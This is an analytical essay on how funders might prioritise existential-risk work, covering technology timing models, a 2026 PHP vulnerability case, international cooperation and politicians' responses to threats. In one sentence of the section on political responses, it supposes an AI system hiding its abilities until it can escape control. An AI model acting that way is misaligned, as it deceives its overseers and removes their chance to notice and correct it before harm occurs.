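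People must also be able to tell the two kinds apart early enough to act. This is hard for basic research, whose uses may appear decades later. A funder who is often wrong reduces risk only slightly. For example, a project with a 60 per cent chance of removing a year of exposure and a 40 per cent chance of adding one removes only a fifth of a year on average. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that people can sometimes foresee a technology's effects and sometimes change its timing, which supports using the idea selectively.

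The third premise is that somebody can change the order in which hazards and protections arrive. One willing donor can speed up a protection, but delaying a hazard takes the cooperation of nearly everyone able to build it, which *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) warns may be hard to get. Von Neumann thought that attempts to keep dangerous research separate would fail within a decade. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2023) replies that even several years could be valuable if transformative AI is near, and that a funder can decline to speed up a field without trying to slow it. Regulators could also limit how widely people use a technology instead of delaying its invention. In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), slow expansion gives society time to learn about the technology and to build institutions and protective technology before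 the harms become harder to undo.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* considers the effects of delaying superintelligent AI by a year. The delay allows more safety research but also leaves more time for someone to build another dangerous technology. Each further year of safety research probably removes less risk than the last, so extending the delay eventually does more harm than good.

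Finally, protective technology reduces risk only if it works. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives a pessimistic assessment of relying on defensive technology while regulating AI only lightly, because this approach would need an effective defence against every weapon of mass destruction. That is a strong objection to defence as a complete strategy, but a weaker one to a single grant, because a vaccine that stops one kind of pandemic still lowers total risk even if nothing stops another kind.

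### If everything speeds up together

If von Neumann was right that nobody can separate useful from harmful technology for long, we can only choose whether to speed up or slow down technology as a whole. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that, under conditions they specify, speeding it up usually lowers the risk that humanity ever suffers an existential catastrophe.

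Their first model has no policy in it. The yearly risk depends only on the current level of technology, and the chance of long-term survival depends on the yearly risks added up over all time:

Chance of survival = e^(−cumulative risk)

Suppose humanity must pass through a century-long stage of technology that carries a 0.2 per cent risk of catastrophe each year, after which humanity is safe. The chance of survival is 82 per cent. If technology advances twice as fast, the stage lasts 50 years and the chance of survival rises to 90 per cent. If technology stops advancing during the dangerous stage, catastrophe is eventually certain. If no safe stage exists, catastrophe is eventually certain at any speed, so faster progress doesn't change the chance of long-term survival.

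This works only if everything that affects the risk speeds up equally. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which dangerous technology accelerates while safety policies and tools improve on a fixed timetable. A finite cumulative risk can then become infinite, which reduces the chance of survival to zero. The timing example with 8 years of deployment fails for the same reason.

Their second model explains why a safe stage might come at all. In it, a planner decides what share, x, of potential output people consume, and gives up the rest for safety:

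Yearly risk = constant × (technology)^α × x^β

Better technology raises the risk, and consuming a smaller share of output lowers it. In the model, β must be greater than α, so that a society that holds its consumption fixed and spends every gain in output on safety becomes safer. At first people are poor and value extra consumption highly, so the planner gives up no consumption for safety and the risk rises. Later, extra consumption matters less and the future is worth more, so the planner spends more and more on safety and the risk falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve.

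In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the yearly existential risk is 0.1 per cent today and starts to fall in about 25 years. Humanity has roughly a 65 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely, and a sudden leap equal to ten years of technological progress raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. In the long run, technology grows by 2 per cent a year and the yearly risk falls by 0.4 per cent a year. Consumption grows by only 0.8 per cent a year because safety takes a growing share of output.

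Long-term survival is possible in this model only if relative risk aversion exceeds 1, because otherwise the planner never gives up enough consumption. Martin and Pindyck needed the same condition for their result about background disasters. In an early version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Aschenbrenner found that catastrophe is also unavoidable if a larger economy adds too much danger and the returns to research diminish too quickly.

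Much of the danger may come from inventing and testing new technology, rather than from having it. The effect of speed on total risk then depends on whether running experiments at the same time is more dangerous than running them one after another. If each experiment carries the same risk either way, speed makes no difference. If doubling the pace quadruples the yearly risk, it doubles the total risk, because the danger lasts half as long.

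The best speed then depends on both kinds of risk. Suppose that at today's pace the existing dangers add 0.20 to cumulative risk and experiments add 0.05, again with doubling the pace quadrupling the yearly risk from experiments:

| Pace of technology | From existing dangers | From experiments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As today | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Twice as fast | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Four times as fast | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

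*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), a later version of the paper, concludes that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

The 2024 paper also finds that good policy makes acceleration safer, partly because some precautions cover many experiments. For example, one sewage-monitoring system can check for leaks from every laboratory, though each laboratory still needs its own protective equipment.

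Thorstad objects that dangerous technology, not consumption, causes the worst risks, but this objection applies less to this version, in which technology itself raises the risk. The assumption of good policy is harder to defend. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum post about the early version, pointed out that countries may develop dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could reverse their result, and cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that actual policy is far from optimal. *The Economics of p(doom)* adds that an advanced AI whose values become fixed before people recognise the danger of growth might never put enough into safety.

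Even if the model is right, faster growth may not be the best use of funding. A comment on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suggests spending a larger share of resources on safety at the same rate of growth, which would lower the peak of the curve instead of bringing it forward. In the simulation, advancing the whole world's technology by ten years gains less than one percentage point, so a donor who can directly increase safety spending would probably do more good that way.

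### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In a recent computer security case, research sped up while deployment stayed slow. The danger was to websites rather than to humanity's survival, but the dates are well documented.

An outside audit in 2024 pointed to a flaw in how PHP, a programming language that runs on an estimated 70 per cent of websites, handles memory. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that work on the flaw stalled and restarted for months, because nobody knew how to use it to take over a server and every possible repair risked breaking other software. In 2026 the security firm Calif audited PHP with the help of AI and built a working attack. It reported this flaw and a related one on 11 August, and PHP's security team made fixing them its top priority. AI therefore sped up both the search and the decision to prioritise a repair,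 because the working attack ended the argument over whether the problem was urgent.

The PHP project released the fix on 21 October, 71 days after Calif's report, but it protected only the systems where it was installed. In *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026), Dusch, of the PHP Foundation, explained that the project publishes source code, which other organisations must package before most users can install it. The security firm Cisco Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never receive the fix.

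Dusch said that anyone can now turn a repair into an attack much faster than before, because comparing the old and new versions of the software reveals the flaw. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) reports that the companies kept the flaws secret because AI models can produce attacks so fast. The secret leaked, partly through a video that Calif published by mistake, and one distributor released repaired software more than six hours early. Many organisations took their websites offline to be safe.

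Mass attacks did not follow. In *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026), the security company CrowdSec reported attempts to exploit the flaws from 1,187 internet addresses in the first five days. It blocked the first attempt more than three hours before the official fix came out. It also found that no public attack yet worked reliably on a standard PHP installation, so the limited damage doesn't prove that defenders acted faster than attackers. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security industry overreacted.

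The most useful protection in those first hours may have come from firewall companies such as Cloudflare, which prepared rules to block attacks before they reached a website. These rules could protect many customers without waiting for each to update PHP. CrowdSec's rule was running nearly four hours before the official fix appeared. Fixing PHP itself took longer. In November, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported that one of the October fixes had been incomplete.

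### When the protection needs factories and trials

Defenders can copy a software patch at almost no cost, but a vaccine has to be tested in trials and manufactured, and AI can't speed up an immune response. Researchers settled on the design of Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, but American regulators didn't authorise it until December, so an instant design would have saved only those few days.

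The hazard may depend much more on research. Clancy cites a 2014 book in which Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that the main obstacle to biological weapons had been the difficulty of the laboratory work, whereas nuclear terrorists would have struggled to get materials. AI systems that teach laboratory skills could lower this obstacle without increasing the capacity to make vaccines. The need for practical skills that nobody has written down may still hold attackers back, but easier weapons development without more vaccine capacity would resemble the last row of the timing table.

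In his report, Clancy estimates what this means for funding science as a whole. Ignoring the new dangers, he finds that spending a dollar on science does about 70 times as much good as giving it to someone who earns $50,000 a year. He then assumes that science will at some point make engineered pandemics much more likely, and that faster science brings that point forward. If no catastrophe could end civilisation, the benefits would still outweigh the harm unless the new dangers killed more than about 0.15 per cent of people each year, which is much more than forecasters expect.

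The possibility of extinction makes the result much less certain. Clancy uses a tournament in which 170 people, half experts and half generalists with good forecasting records, debated these risks. He calculates that the experts' answers imply a yearly extinction risk about 140 times the one implied by the generalists' answers. In one version of his model, faster science does more harm than good on the experts' figures if the future is worth more than 100 years of today's welfare, a threshold that is vastly higher on the generalists' figures. Clancy leans towards the generalists. If science will eventually make engineered pandemics less dangerous, speeding it up could also shorten the dangerous period, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model.

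He also describes a case in which it would lengthen that period. Donors might speed up academic biology, and so the ability to make weapons, while the best defences come from AI that companies develop independently. The weapons would then arrive earlier, but the defences would not.

### What this changes for a funder

A higher response rate favours research on risks where protection is delayed by research. In the timing example, suppose all research has already doubled in speed. A protection that needs only research is then 5 years away, and halving that time again would make it ready before the hazard arrives. If the protection instead needs one more year of research and then 8 years of deployment, halving the research time would save only six months. Halving the deployment time would save 4 years and cut the exposed period from 6 years to 2.

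In the multiplier model, research on the first kind of protection is highly sensitive to the response rate, while research on the second kind has low sensitivity. Asteroid deflection remains among the most sensitive because the hazard does not speed up. AI safety research can also benefit greatly if it keeps pace with capabilities research and companies adopt the results. The share of a vaccine's benefit that comes from new technology suggests too high a sensitivity for vaccine design.

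If faster research lengthens the exposed period, pandemics become more dangerous, and money that shortens trials or builds factories in advance becomes more valuable. A funder that raises its estimate of the response rate might therefore move money from vaccine design to vaccine production, and keep its total spending on pandemics the same or even increase it. Where money can't shorten deployment, the funder can still try to delay the hazard or pay for protection that is ready before it arrives, such as stockpiles of good masks.

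## Relations between governments

Delaying a dangerous technology usually requires every government that could build it to agree, and governments that distrust each other rarely do. Poor relations raise existential risk because governments may go to war, race to build dangerous technology, or fail to provide protection that would benefit all of them.

### War, races and missing protection

80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* puts the chance of a war between great powers, the world's most powerful countries, at about one in three before 2050. Such wars have broken out about twice a century over the past 500 years, or about a 2 per cent chance each year. At that rate, there is only a 20 per cent chance of going 80 years without one. The absence of such a war since 1945 is therefore some, but not strong, evidence that they have become rarer.

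How often such a war would end in an existential catastrophe is much less certain. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller's statistical model of wars since 1816 gives each war at least a one in 3,300 chance of causing extinction, or about 1.5 per cent over 50 wars. 80,000 Hours thinks this is too high, because the model extrapolates to a war more than 100 times as deadly as the Second World War. Adding up rough guesses for each type of weapon gives 0.025 per cent. 80,000 Hours' final range for the chance that war itself ruins humanity's long-term future this century is 0.05 to 2 per cent. Toby Ord said on episode *#72* of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020) that great power war effectively adds more than one percentage point of existential risk over the next century, far more than all natural risks combined.

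A great power war could cause several catastrophes at once, since the countries fighting it might use nuclear, biological and AI-controlled weapons within the same few months. Removing just one of these dangers may therefore reduce the total risk only a little.

Arms races can be dangerous even if they never lead to war. One government arms for its own defence, a rival takes this as a threat and arms too, and both end up less safe. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, but the number of nuclear warheads in the world rose from about 300 in 1950 to more than 64,000 in 1986. Something similar may have happened with biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans them, in 1972 and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*, by the donor advisory organisation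 Founders Pledge, cites the Soviet defector Ken Alibek, who wrote that the Soviets took defensive research at Fort Detrick in Maryland as a sign of a hidden American weapons programme. One defector's memoir can't establish why Soviet leaders acted as they did, but it shows how easily a rival can misread defensive research.

The third route, missing protection, often begins with a dispute over something else. In 2022, China withdrew from climate talks with the United States in protest over Taiwan. The same year, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Russian delegation reportedly hampered efforts to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention.

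Relations between governments are a shared driver as well as a risk factor, because a lack of protection changes what a donor's money can achieve. How much these relations matter to a project depends on how many governments have to take part.

### One provider, the sum of efforts, or every participant

Much of the protection against existential risk is a global public good, meaning that every country benefits whether or not it has paid. The economist Scott Barrett describes three kinds in *Why we need to focus on global public goods*, an essay published by the research institute Resources for the Future. Todd Sandler, another economist, uses the same three among others in *COVID-19 Activities* (2023). They differ in how countries' contributions combine:

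- Best shot: protection = the largest single contribution
- Summation: protection = all the contributions added together
- Weakest link: protection = the smallest single contribution

Barrett's example of a best shot is deflecting an asteroid, which one country could do for everyone. Limiting climate change is a summation good, because the climate responds to the world's total emissions. Eradicating smallpox depended on the weakest link. The last naturally occurring case was in Somalia in 1977. If health workers had failed to isolate that patient and vaccinate his contacts, the disease might still exist. Somalia's government collapsed in 1991, and Barrett doubts that the world could eradicate smallpox today.

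Under summation, where countries' contributions add up, each country is tempted to let others do the work. Sandler points out that this temptation disappears with a weakest-link good, because a country that contributes nothing gets nothing. The usual problem is that some countries can't afford their part. Rich countries can pay for them, but each would rather another rich country did so. Help therefore becomes less likely as more countries need it, and also as more countries can give it.

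An invented example shows how much the kind of good matters. Suppose ten states each independently do their part with a probability of 0.9, and worsening relations then lower that probability to 0.8.

| Protection requires | Chance of success at 0.9 | Chance of success at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten states | 35% | 11% |
| At least eight | 93% | 68% |
| At least one | almost 100% | almost 100% |

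If ten states act independently and each one's chance of acting falls from 90 to 80 per cent, the chance that all ten act falls from about 35 to 11 per cent. When one state is enough, the chance of failure rises only from one in 10 billion to about one in 10 million. If protection is proportional to the sum of their efforts, average protection falls from 90 to 80 per cent of the maximum.

In the multiplier model, a project's sensitivity to the reliability of states is 10 if it needs all ten states, 2 if it needs two, 1 if the states' contributions are added together, and close to zero if any single state can complete it.

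Governments don't decide independently, because they watch each other and a crisis can make all of them less cooperative at once. In the extreme case, either all ten act or none does, and the chance of success falls from 90 to 80 per cent for every kind of good. Agreements that need every government are then more likely to succeed than the table suggests, and protection that needs only one provider is less reliable.

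Uncertainty about the danger can also stop countries from cooperating. In *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes*, Barrett (2012) finds that uncertainty about the threshold for a climate catastrophe typically makes coordination collapse, because no country knows how much effort is enough, while uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be makes no difference to whether a treaty works. In the experiment in *All It Takes Is One* (2021), uncertainty about the threshold had no effect on contributions under summation, where contributions were added together, but was particularly harmful under weakest link, where nobody could make up for one person's low contribution. Non-binding pledges helped in both cases, and more under weakest link. This is only modest evidence in favour of non-binding agreements between states, because people in a laboratory have less to lose by keeping a promise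 than governments do.

### Which risks depend most on good relations

Of the five risks considered here, asteroid impact is the least sensitive to relations between governments. Barrett argues that if astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit in 25 years, the only real limit on deflecting it would be technical, because one rich country would gain enough to pay for the whole project. The incentive is weaker before anyone has found such an asteroid. According to a review of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, goods that one country could provide alone still tend to be undersupplied, since leaders would rather another capable country paid. A donor who funds telescopes or deflection research can largely ignore the state of diplomacy.

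Work on pandemics includes all three kinds. Sandler classifies identifying a virus and developing a vaccine as best shots, stockpiling protective equipment as summation, and quarantine and tracking outbreaks as weakest links. A vaccine can also change kind over time. One company can invent it, but if many people in poor countries remain unvaccinated, new strains can develop there and spread everywhere. Preventing engineered pandemics is closer to a weakest link from the start, because one badly run laboratory could release a dangerous virus. Bad relations between governments therefore do little harm to vaccine research, more to vaccination, and a great deal to international rules for laboratories.

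Extreme climate change depends mostly on total emissions, so one uncooperative government does limited damage unless it is a very large emitter. Barrett's essay, which predates the Paris Agreement, shows the weakness of agreements without enforcement. Canada, for example, had signed the Kyoto Protocol but was exceeding its limit by more than 30 per cent. The Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017) cites an estimate that a medium-high emissions path has a 3 per cent chance of eventually causing 10°C of warming, close to the level at which most of the planet might become uninhabitable.

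One country could, however, cool the planet alone by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. That would turn a summation good into a best-shot good, but it would also give countries a new reason to maintain good relations. Other countries might blame the spraying for droughts or try to reverse the cooling. If a war or another disaster stopped a large programme for more than a few months, the suppressed warming would return very quickly.

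Preventing nuclear war is probably the most sensitive to relations between governments. AI Impacts (2016) puts nuclear non-proliferation in another of Barrett's categories, mutual restraint, in which countries provide the good by not doing something. Restraint resembles a weakest link, since one country that builds or fires weapons can undo the restraint of all the others. The number of countries that must agree varies, though. Global Priorities Project expects that averting nuclear war will take cooperation by most or all nations, but also reports that the United States and Russia held more than 90 per cent of the weapons. An agreement between those two would cover most of the danger. A country can also take some useful measures without any agreement, such as making its own warning systems less prone to false alarms.

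One AI laboratory could discover how to control a very capable system and publish the method for everyone, so technical research is close to a best-shot problem. But if a single uncontrolled system could do worldwide harm, keeping such systems out of use depends on the least careful developer. At present, an agreement between the few countries whose companies build the most capable systems might be enough to prevent their use. If these systems become cheaper to build, more governments will have to take part, and work on international rules will depend more on relations between them.

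When relations worsen, the sensitive risks may themselves grow, so a donor can't assume that money should move away from them. Suppose worsening relations double the chance of nuclear war and, as before, lower each state's probability of cooperating from 0.9 to 0.8. If a treaty that needs ten states would remove a fixed share of the risk, its expected value falls by 38 per cent. The expected value of a hotline that needs only two states rises by 58 per cent, because the doubled risk outweighs the smaller chance of agreement. A donor might therefore keep money in nuclear work but move it from ambitious treaties to modest arrangements between a few rivals.

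### What arms control has achieved

The simplest success is the hotline between Washington and Moscow. Kennedy and Khrushchev set it up because exchanging messages during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had been slow and dangerous. It cost little and served both sides, so neither had much reason to cheat.

The number of nuclear warheads has fallen from more than 64,000 in 1986 to around 10,000. Treaties limited what each side could keep and let it check on the other, but the Cold War also ended during this period, so the treaties explain only part of the decline. The danger has not fallen in proportion, since a small fraction of the remaining warheads could kill hundreds of millions of people.

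The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is a clearer example of how an agreement can slow an arms race. It restricted systems for shooting down incoming missiles. Such defences can fuel an arms race because the cheapest way to counter them is to build more missiles. They also favour whoever strikes first, because they cope better with a weakened retaliation than with a full attack. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

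By contrast, the Biological Weapons Convention did not stop the Soviet programme. It has no inspectors, and it is harder to tell a vaccine plant from a weapons plant in satellite images than to count missile silos. According to Wiblin and colleagues, the convention had four employees in 2020 and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's restaurant. A donor who funds more staff or better inspection methods could make a large proportional difference to such a small institution, but only if governments agree to use them.

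### Whether outside money can improve relations

Donors can fund unofficial talks between experts and former officials of rival countries, known as Track II diplomacy. The best-known example is the Pugwash conferences, which began bringing American and Soviet scientists together in 1957. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that American scientists used these contacts to persuade Soviet colleagues that missile defences were dangerous, and that the Soviet scientists then persuaded their leaders. A single businessman, Cyrus Eaton, provided the initial money. If Evangelista is right, Eaton's money was extraordinarily well spent. But researchers chose to study Pugwash because it seemed to have worked, so it is weak evidence of how well the average dialogue works.

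Founders Pledge has made or advised on grants for several such talks, including $100,000 for discussions of AI between American and Chinese participants and $200,000 for discussions of nuclear risks. It says the talks could help because participants can explain what their governments intend, work out the details of a possible agreement, and keep a channel open when official contact breaks down. At one of the nuclear meetings, Chinese participants reportedly said that their country would not make nuclear threats over Taiwan. Governments can't rely on such an assurance alone, but they can compare it with other intelligence.

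Founders Pledge does not claim to have proved that the talks work. It is sceptical of a popular argument from psychology that people become less prejudiced once they meet. A review of many studies found a correlation of −0.215 between contact and prejudice, so contact accounts for less than 5 per cent of the variation in prejudice. Prejudice also may not be what divides two governments with opposing interests.

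The area can look neglected or crowded, depending on whether one counts a single method or the whole problem. Founders Pledge, itself one of the largest funders, counts only $1 million to $4 million a year in philanthropic money for unofficial diplomacy involving the United States. 80,000 Hours estimates that about 13,000 people work on preventing the worst great power conflicts, mostly in the American government, compared with an earlier estimate of about 400 working on existential risks from AI. A donor needs to know what an extra dialogue would add to the work of those officials.

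The main argument for working on great power conflict is that such conflict increases several risks at once. 80,000 Hours identifies five: conventional war, nuclear war, biological weapons, AI and future technologies. The arguments against it are that many people already have strong reasons to prevent war, and that it is often unclear what would help. Scholars of international relations disagree about when deterrence works and whether economic ties make countries more peaceful, so a donor could pay for advice that makes war more likely.

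80,000 Hours guesses that reducing the chance of conflict is at least ten times as hard as reducing a specific risk by the same amount. If conflict contributes to five risks and the same effort makes a tenth as much progress on each, working on conflict gives half the benefit of working on one risk directly. It therefore recommends that most people work on a specific risk unless they would be two or three times as effective at working on conflict. This calculation assumes that the five risks are similar in size and that each comes entirely from conflict. If conflict causes only half of each risk, the benefit falls to a quarter. If it causes most of one very large risk, such as AI, the benefit could be higher than this estimate.

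The available estimates of existential risk from war vary too widely to show whether a programme of talks would be cost-effective. As a rough illustration, suppose a $1 million programme lowers that risk by a thousandth of its current level, which is an invented figure. 80,000 Hours gives a range of 0.05 to 2 per cent for the risk. At the low end, the programme would look poor, costing $200 million per basis point of risk removed. At the high end, it would look excellent, at $5 million per basis point, just inside Nuño Sempere's ambitious standard of $5.4 million. This uncertainty would remain even if we knew the programme's exact effect on the chance of war.

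### Negotiations in late 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reports in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for a time, while Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. In September, a Kremlin spokesman said that talks on a replacement were overdue and would take a long time (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

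China has resisted a three-way treaty with the United States and Russia. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms Treaty?* (2026) links this to China's smaller arsenal. Including China would make a treaty more useful, because China's arsenal is likely to grow, but also harder to reach. If, to use invented figures again, the United States and Russia would each accept a given text with a probability of 0.8 and China with a probability of 0.3, requiring China to sign lowers the chance of agreement from 64 per cent to 19 per cent.

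Relations improved somewhat in November. Blinova (2026), in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, writes for the Russian state outlet Sputnik that Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks. According to the headline of the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), the three countries will discuss how to do this. Risk reduction can mean hotlines and warnings of missile tests rather than smaller arsenals, and when trust is low, such measures are easier to agree on than cuts. The title of the same organisation's editorial, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), raises the possibility that promises to disarm will again be broken.

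The nuclear discussions are at an early stage, so technical proposals funded by donors can still affect what the three countries agree on. The same work would have been worth less in the summer of 2026, when Kommersant's source said that Russia and the United States had no dialogue on arms control.

Governments have also talked for years in Geneva about rules for autonomous weapons, and the United States and Russia have resisted binding ones. A non-binding text might still help countries coordinate, as pledges did in the experiment, but a government that expects its rivals to ignore the rules has a strong reason to ignore them too.

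The parts of any broader agreement on AI would differ in how many countries must take part for them to work. A promise to disclose incidents is useful even if only some countries make it, because every report helps others avoid the same mistake. But a promise to keep humans in control protects the world only if every country with the most capable systems keeps it.

### When closer coordination is dangerous

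Better relations between governments don't always make the world safer. The Global Priorities Project includes global totalitarianism among the leading existential risks. An international body strong enough to enforce a worldwide ban on dangerous technology might also be able to make its own rule permanent, with no rival state left to oppose it.

Agreements can also draw attention to the weapons they forbid. Wiblin and colleagues note that a treaty against biological weapons directly inspired Japan's programme before the Second World War, because the Japanese reasoned that weapons worth banning must be especially effective. The effect of disarmament is also uncertain, because some researchers believe that large nuclear arsenals make wars between great powers less likely, though far worse if they happen. If so, deep cuts could make a major war more likely but less damaging.

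Countries that coordinate closely may also all make the same mistake. Suppose ten countries each face a 10 per cent chance of choosing a disastrous policy. If they choose independently, the chance that all ten get it wrong is one in 10 billion, but if they adopt a common policy it is 10 per cent. Variety is therefore valuable when one success is enough, such as when countries are trying different vaccines or different ways of feeding people after a disaster. When a single failure would harm everyone, a common policy is safer, because ten independent choices would all be safe only 35 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for one shared choice. Governments can thus gain from common rules on dangerous laboratories and advanced AI while developing their vaccines and emergency plans separately.

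## How politicians respond to new threats

Before governments can agree on common rules, each has to decide that a new danger deserves attention. A funder has to predict these decisions to estimate the value of almost any project, because they determine how much risk would remain if the funder did nothing and whether anyone will use the work it funds.

### Projects that replace government action and projects that need it

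Suppose a charity stockpiles masks, which would cut the risk from pandemics by 1 percentage point if the government does nothing. If the government builds its own stockpile, the charity's masks add nothing. The masks are a substitute for government action. Another charity designs safety rules for laboratories, which would also cut the risk by 1 point, but only if the government makes them law. The rules are a complement to government action. If p is the chance that the government acts:

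Value of the masks = (1 − p) × 1 point

Value of the rules = p × 1 point

| Chance that the government acts | Masks | Laboratory rules |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.7 points | 0.3 points |
| 50% | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 80% | 0.2 points | 0.8 points |

A funder who raises their estimate of p from 30 to 80 per cent goes from preferring the masks by more than two to one to preferring the rules by four to one, without having learned anything about masks or laboratories. A funder who can afford both projects doesn't need to know p, because one of the two always works if the government either does both things or neither.

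Many projects are worth something whether or not the government helps. If vaccine research reduces risk by 0.6 points when the government helps to distribute the vaccine and by 0.5 points when it doesn't, raising the probability of help (p) from 30 to 80 per cent only raises the expected value of the research from 0.53 to 0.58 points.

The masks might also keep some value if the government acts. Suppose total spending on masks would reach $100 million without the government and $2 billion with it. Under logarithmic returns, each of the charity's dollars would do a twentieth as much good if the government acts, rather than none. The value of the masks then falls from about 0.72 to 0.24 points, which is close to the result in the simple version.

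In the multiplier model, the rules have a sensitivity of 1 to p, and the masks have a sensitivity of −p ÷ (1 − p), which is about −0.4 when p is 30 per cent and −4 when p is 80 per cent. Small changes in political mood therefore affect a substitute such as the masks most when the government is already likely to act.

Governments may also act late, which makes private substitutes for government action more valuable and new laws less valuable. A private monitoring network that removes 0.1 points of risk a year until the government builds its own is worth 0.3 points if the government takes 3 years and 1.2 points if it takes 12. Over a 15-year period, rules that remove 0.1 points a year once they become law are worth 1.2 points if passing them takes 3 years and 0.3 points if it takes 12.

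### Reasons to expect too little action, or more

Politicians serve short terms, and catastrophes are rare. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley use Toby Ord's estimates to derive a risk of about 1.85 per cent per decade that a nuclear war, engineered pandemic or AI disaster will kill at least five billion people. At that rate, the chance of such a catastrophe during a four-year presidential term is about 0.7 per cent. A president will almost certainly leave office before one happens, even after ignoring the danger, and so would almost certainly have nothing to show for spending heavily on prevention.

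Most of the people who would benefit from reducing an existential risk can't vote for the politicians who decide whether to fund the work. About 4 per cent of the world's population lives in the United States, so an American government that counts only its own citizens ignores about 96 per cent of the living people it might save. Future generations can't vote at all. An unprecedented danger also has no record of past losses to justify a budget, and often no agency is responsible for it.

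A catastrophe that kills most of humanity would kill most voters too, so voters have a selfish reason to want protection. Politicians who have ignored predictions of a large disaster may act after a small one. Suppose a government has an 80 per cent chance of acting if a warning event comes first and a 10 per cent chance if none does. The overall chance of action is then 73 per cent for a danger with a 90 per cent chance of giving such a warning, and 31 per cent for a danger with a 30 per cent chance. Natural pandemics give frequent warnings because smaller outbreaks are common. An AI system that hid its abilities until it could escape control might give none, so politicians with the same habits could respond very differently to the two risks.

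### What voters reward

The best-known evidence that elections discourage prevention comes from storms, floods and droughts. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, studied the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in almost all of the 3,141 US counties. They added up federal spending in the three years before each election on relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and on preparedness, such as flood control. They then compared each county with itself across elections, adjusting for national swings, so that its usual politics and climate would not distort the result.

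Raising relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, or one extra vote for about $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote, and even at the upper end of the margin of error, the same increase would have gained only about 0.12 points.

Voters were overlooking a good investment in disaster preparedness. Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar of preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in total. The margin of error puts the $7 figure between roughly $1.60 and $13, but even the low end exceeds the cost. Yet from 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $195 million a year on preparedness, compared with $3.05 billion a year on relief.

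In the study, voters ignored preparedness projects even when one administration had started and finished them, so the problem is probably not just that a later president gets the credit. Relief won votes when it went directly to individuals, but not when it paid for public purposes such as clearing debris. This is discouraging for existential risk reduction, which protects everybody but rarely pays anyone in particular.

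More recent research suggests that voters value prevention more than these results imply. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) points out that Healy and Malhotra inferred preferences from votes without asking people what they wanted. It describes research on referendums, which found that people do act on their opinions and vote for prevention. It also cites a 2023 survey that asked voters to divide $100 million between relief and preparedness. The median voter gave 48 per cent to preparedness, or 92 cents for each dollar of relief, compared with the 5 cents the federal government was spending before the 2004 election.

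A voter can favour flood defences in a survey and never learn which politician funded them, so both sets of results may be right. Politicians may also misjudge the public. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, legislators typically think that people care more about help after a disaster than about preparing for one. If so, politicians might respond to better evidence of what voters want. Floods are an imperfect guide to extinction, because nobody would be left afterwards to receive relief or vote for whoever provided it.

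### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if they care only about their present citizens. They use the method American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. Their proposed package includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, monitoring of waterways and sewage for new diseases, measures against nuclear war, and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to cut the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

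Such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, so the package lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. The value to Americans follows in three steps:

- 0.055 per cent × 330 million people = 181,500 expected lives saved
- 181,500 × $7 million, the lowest value of a life that the Department of Transportation uses = $1.27 trillion
- $1.27 trillion, discounted at 7 per cent a year for ten years = $646 billion

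About 80 per cent of this benefit, worth $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, so the package passes a cost-benefit test even if we give no weight to later generations. With less cautious assumptions (a 0.5-percentage-point cut in risk, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3 per cent), the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

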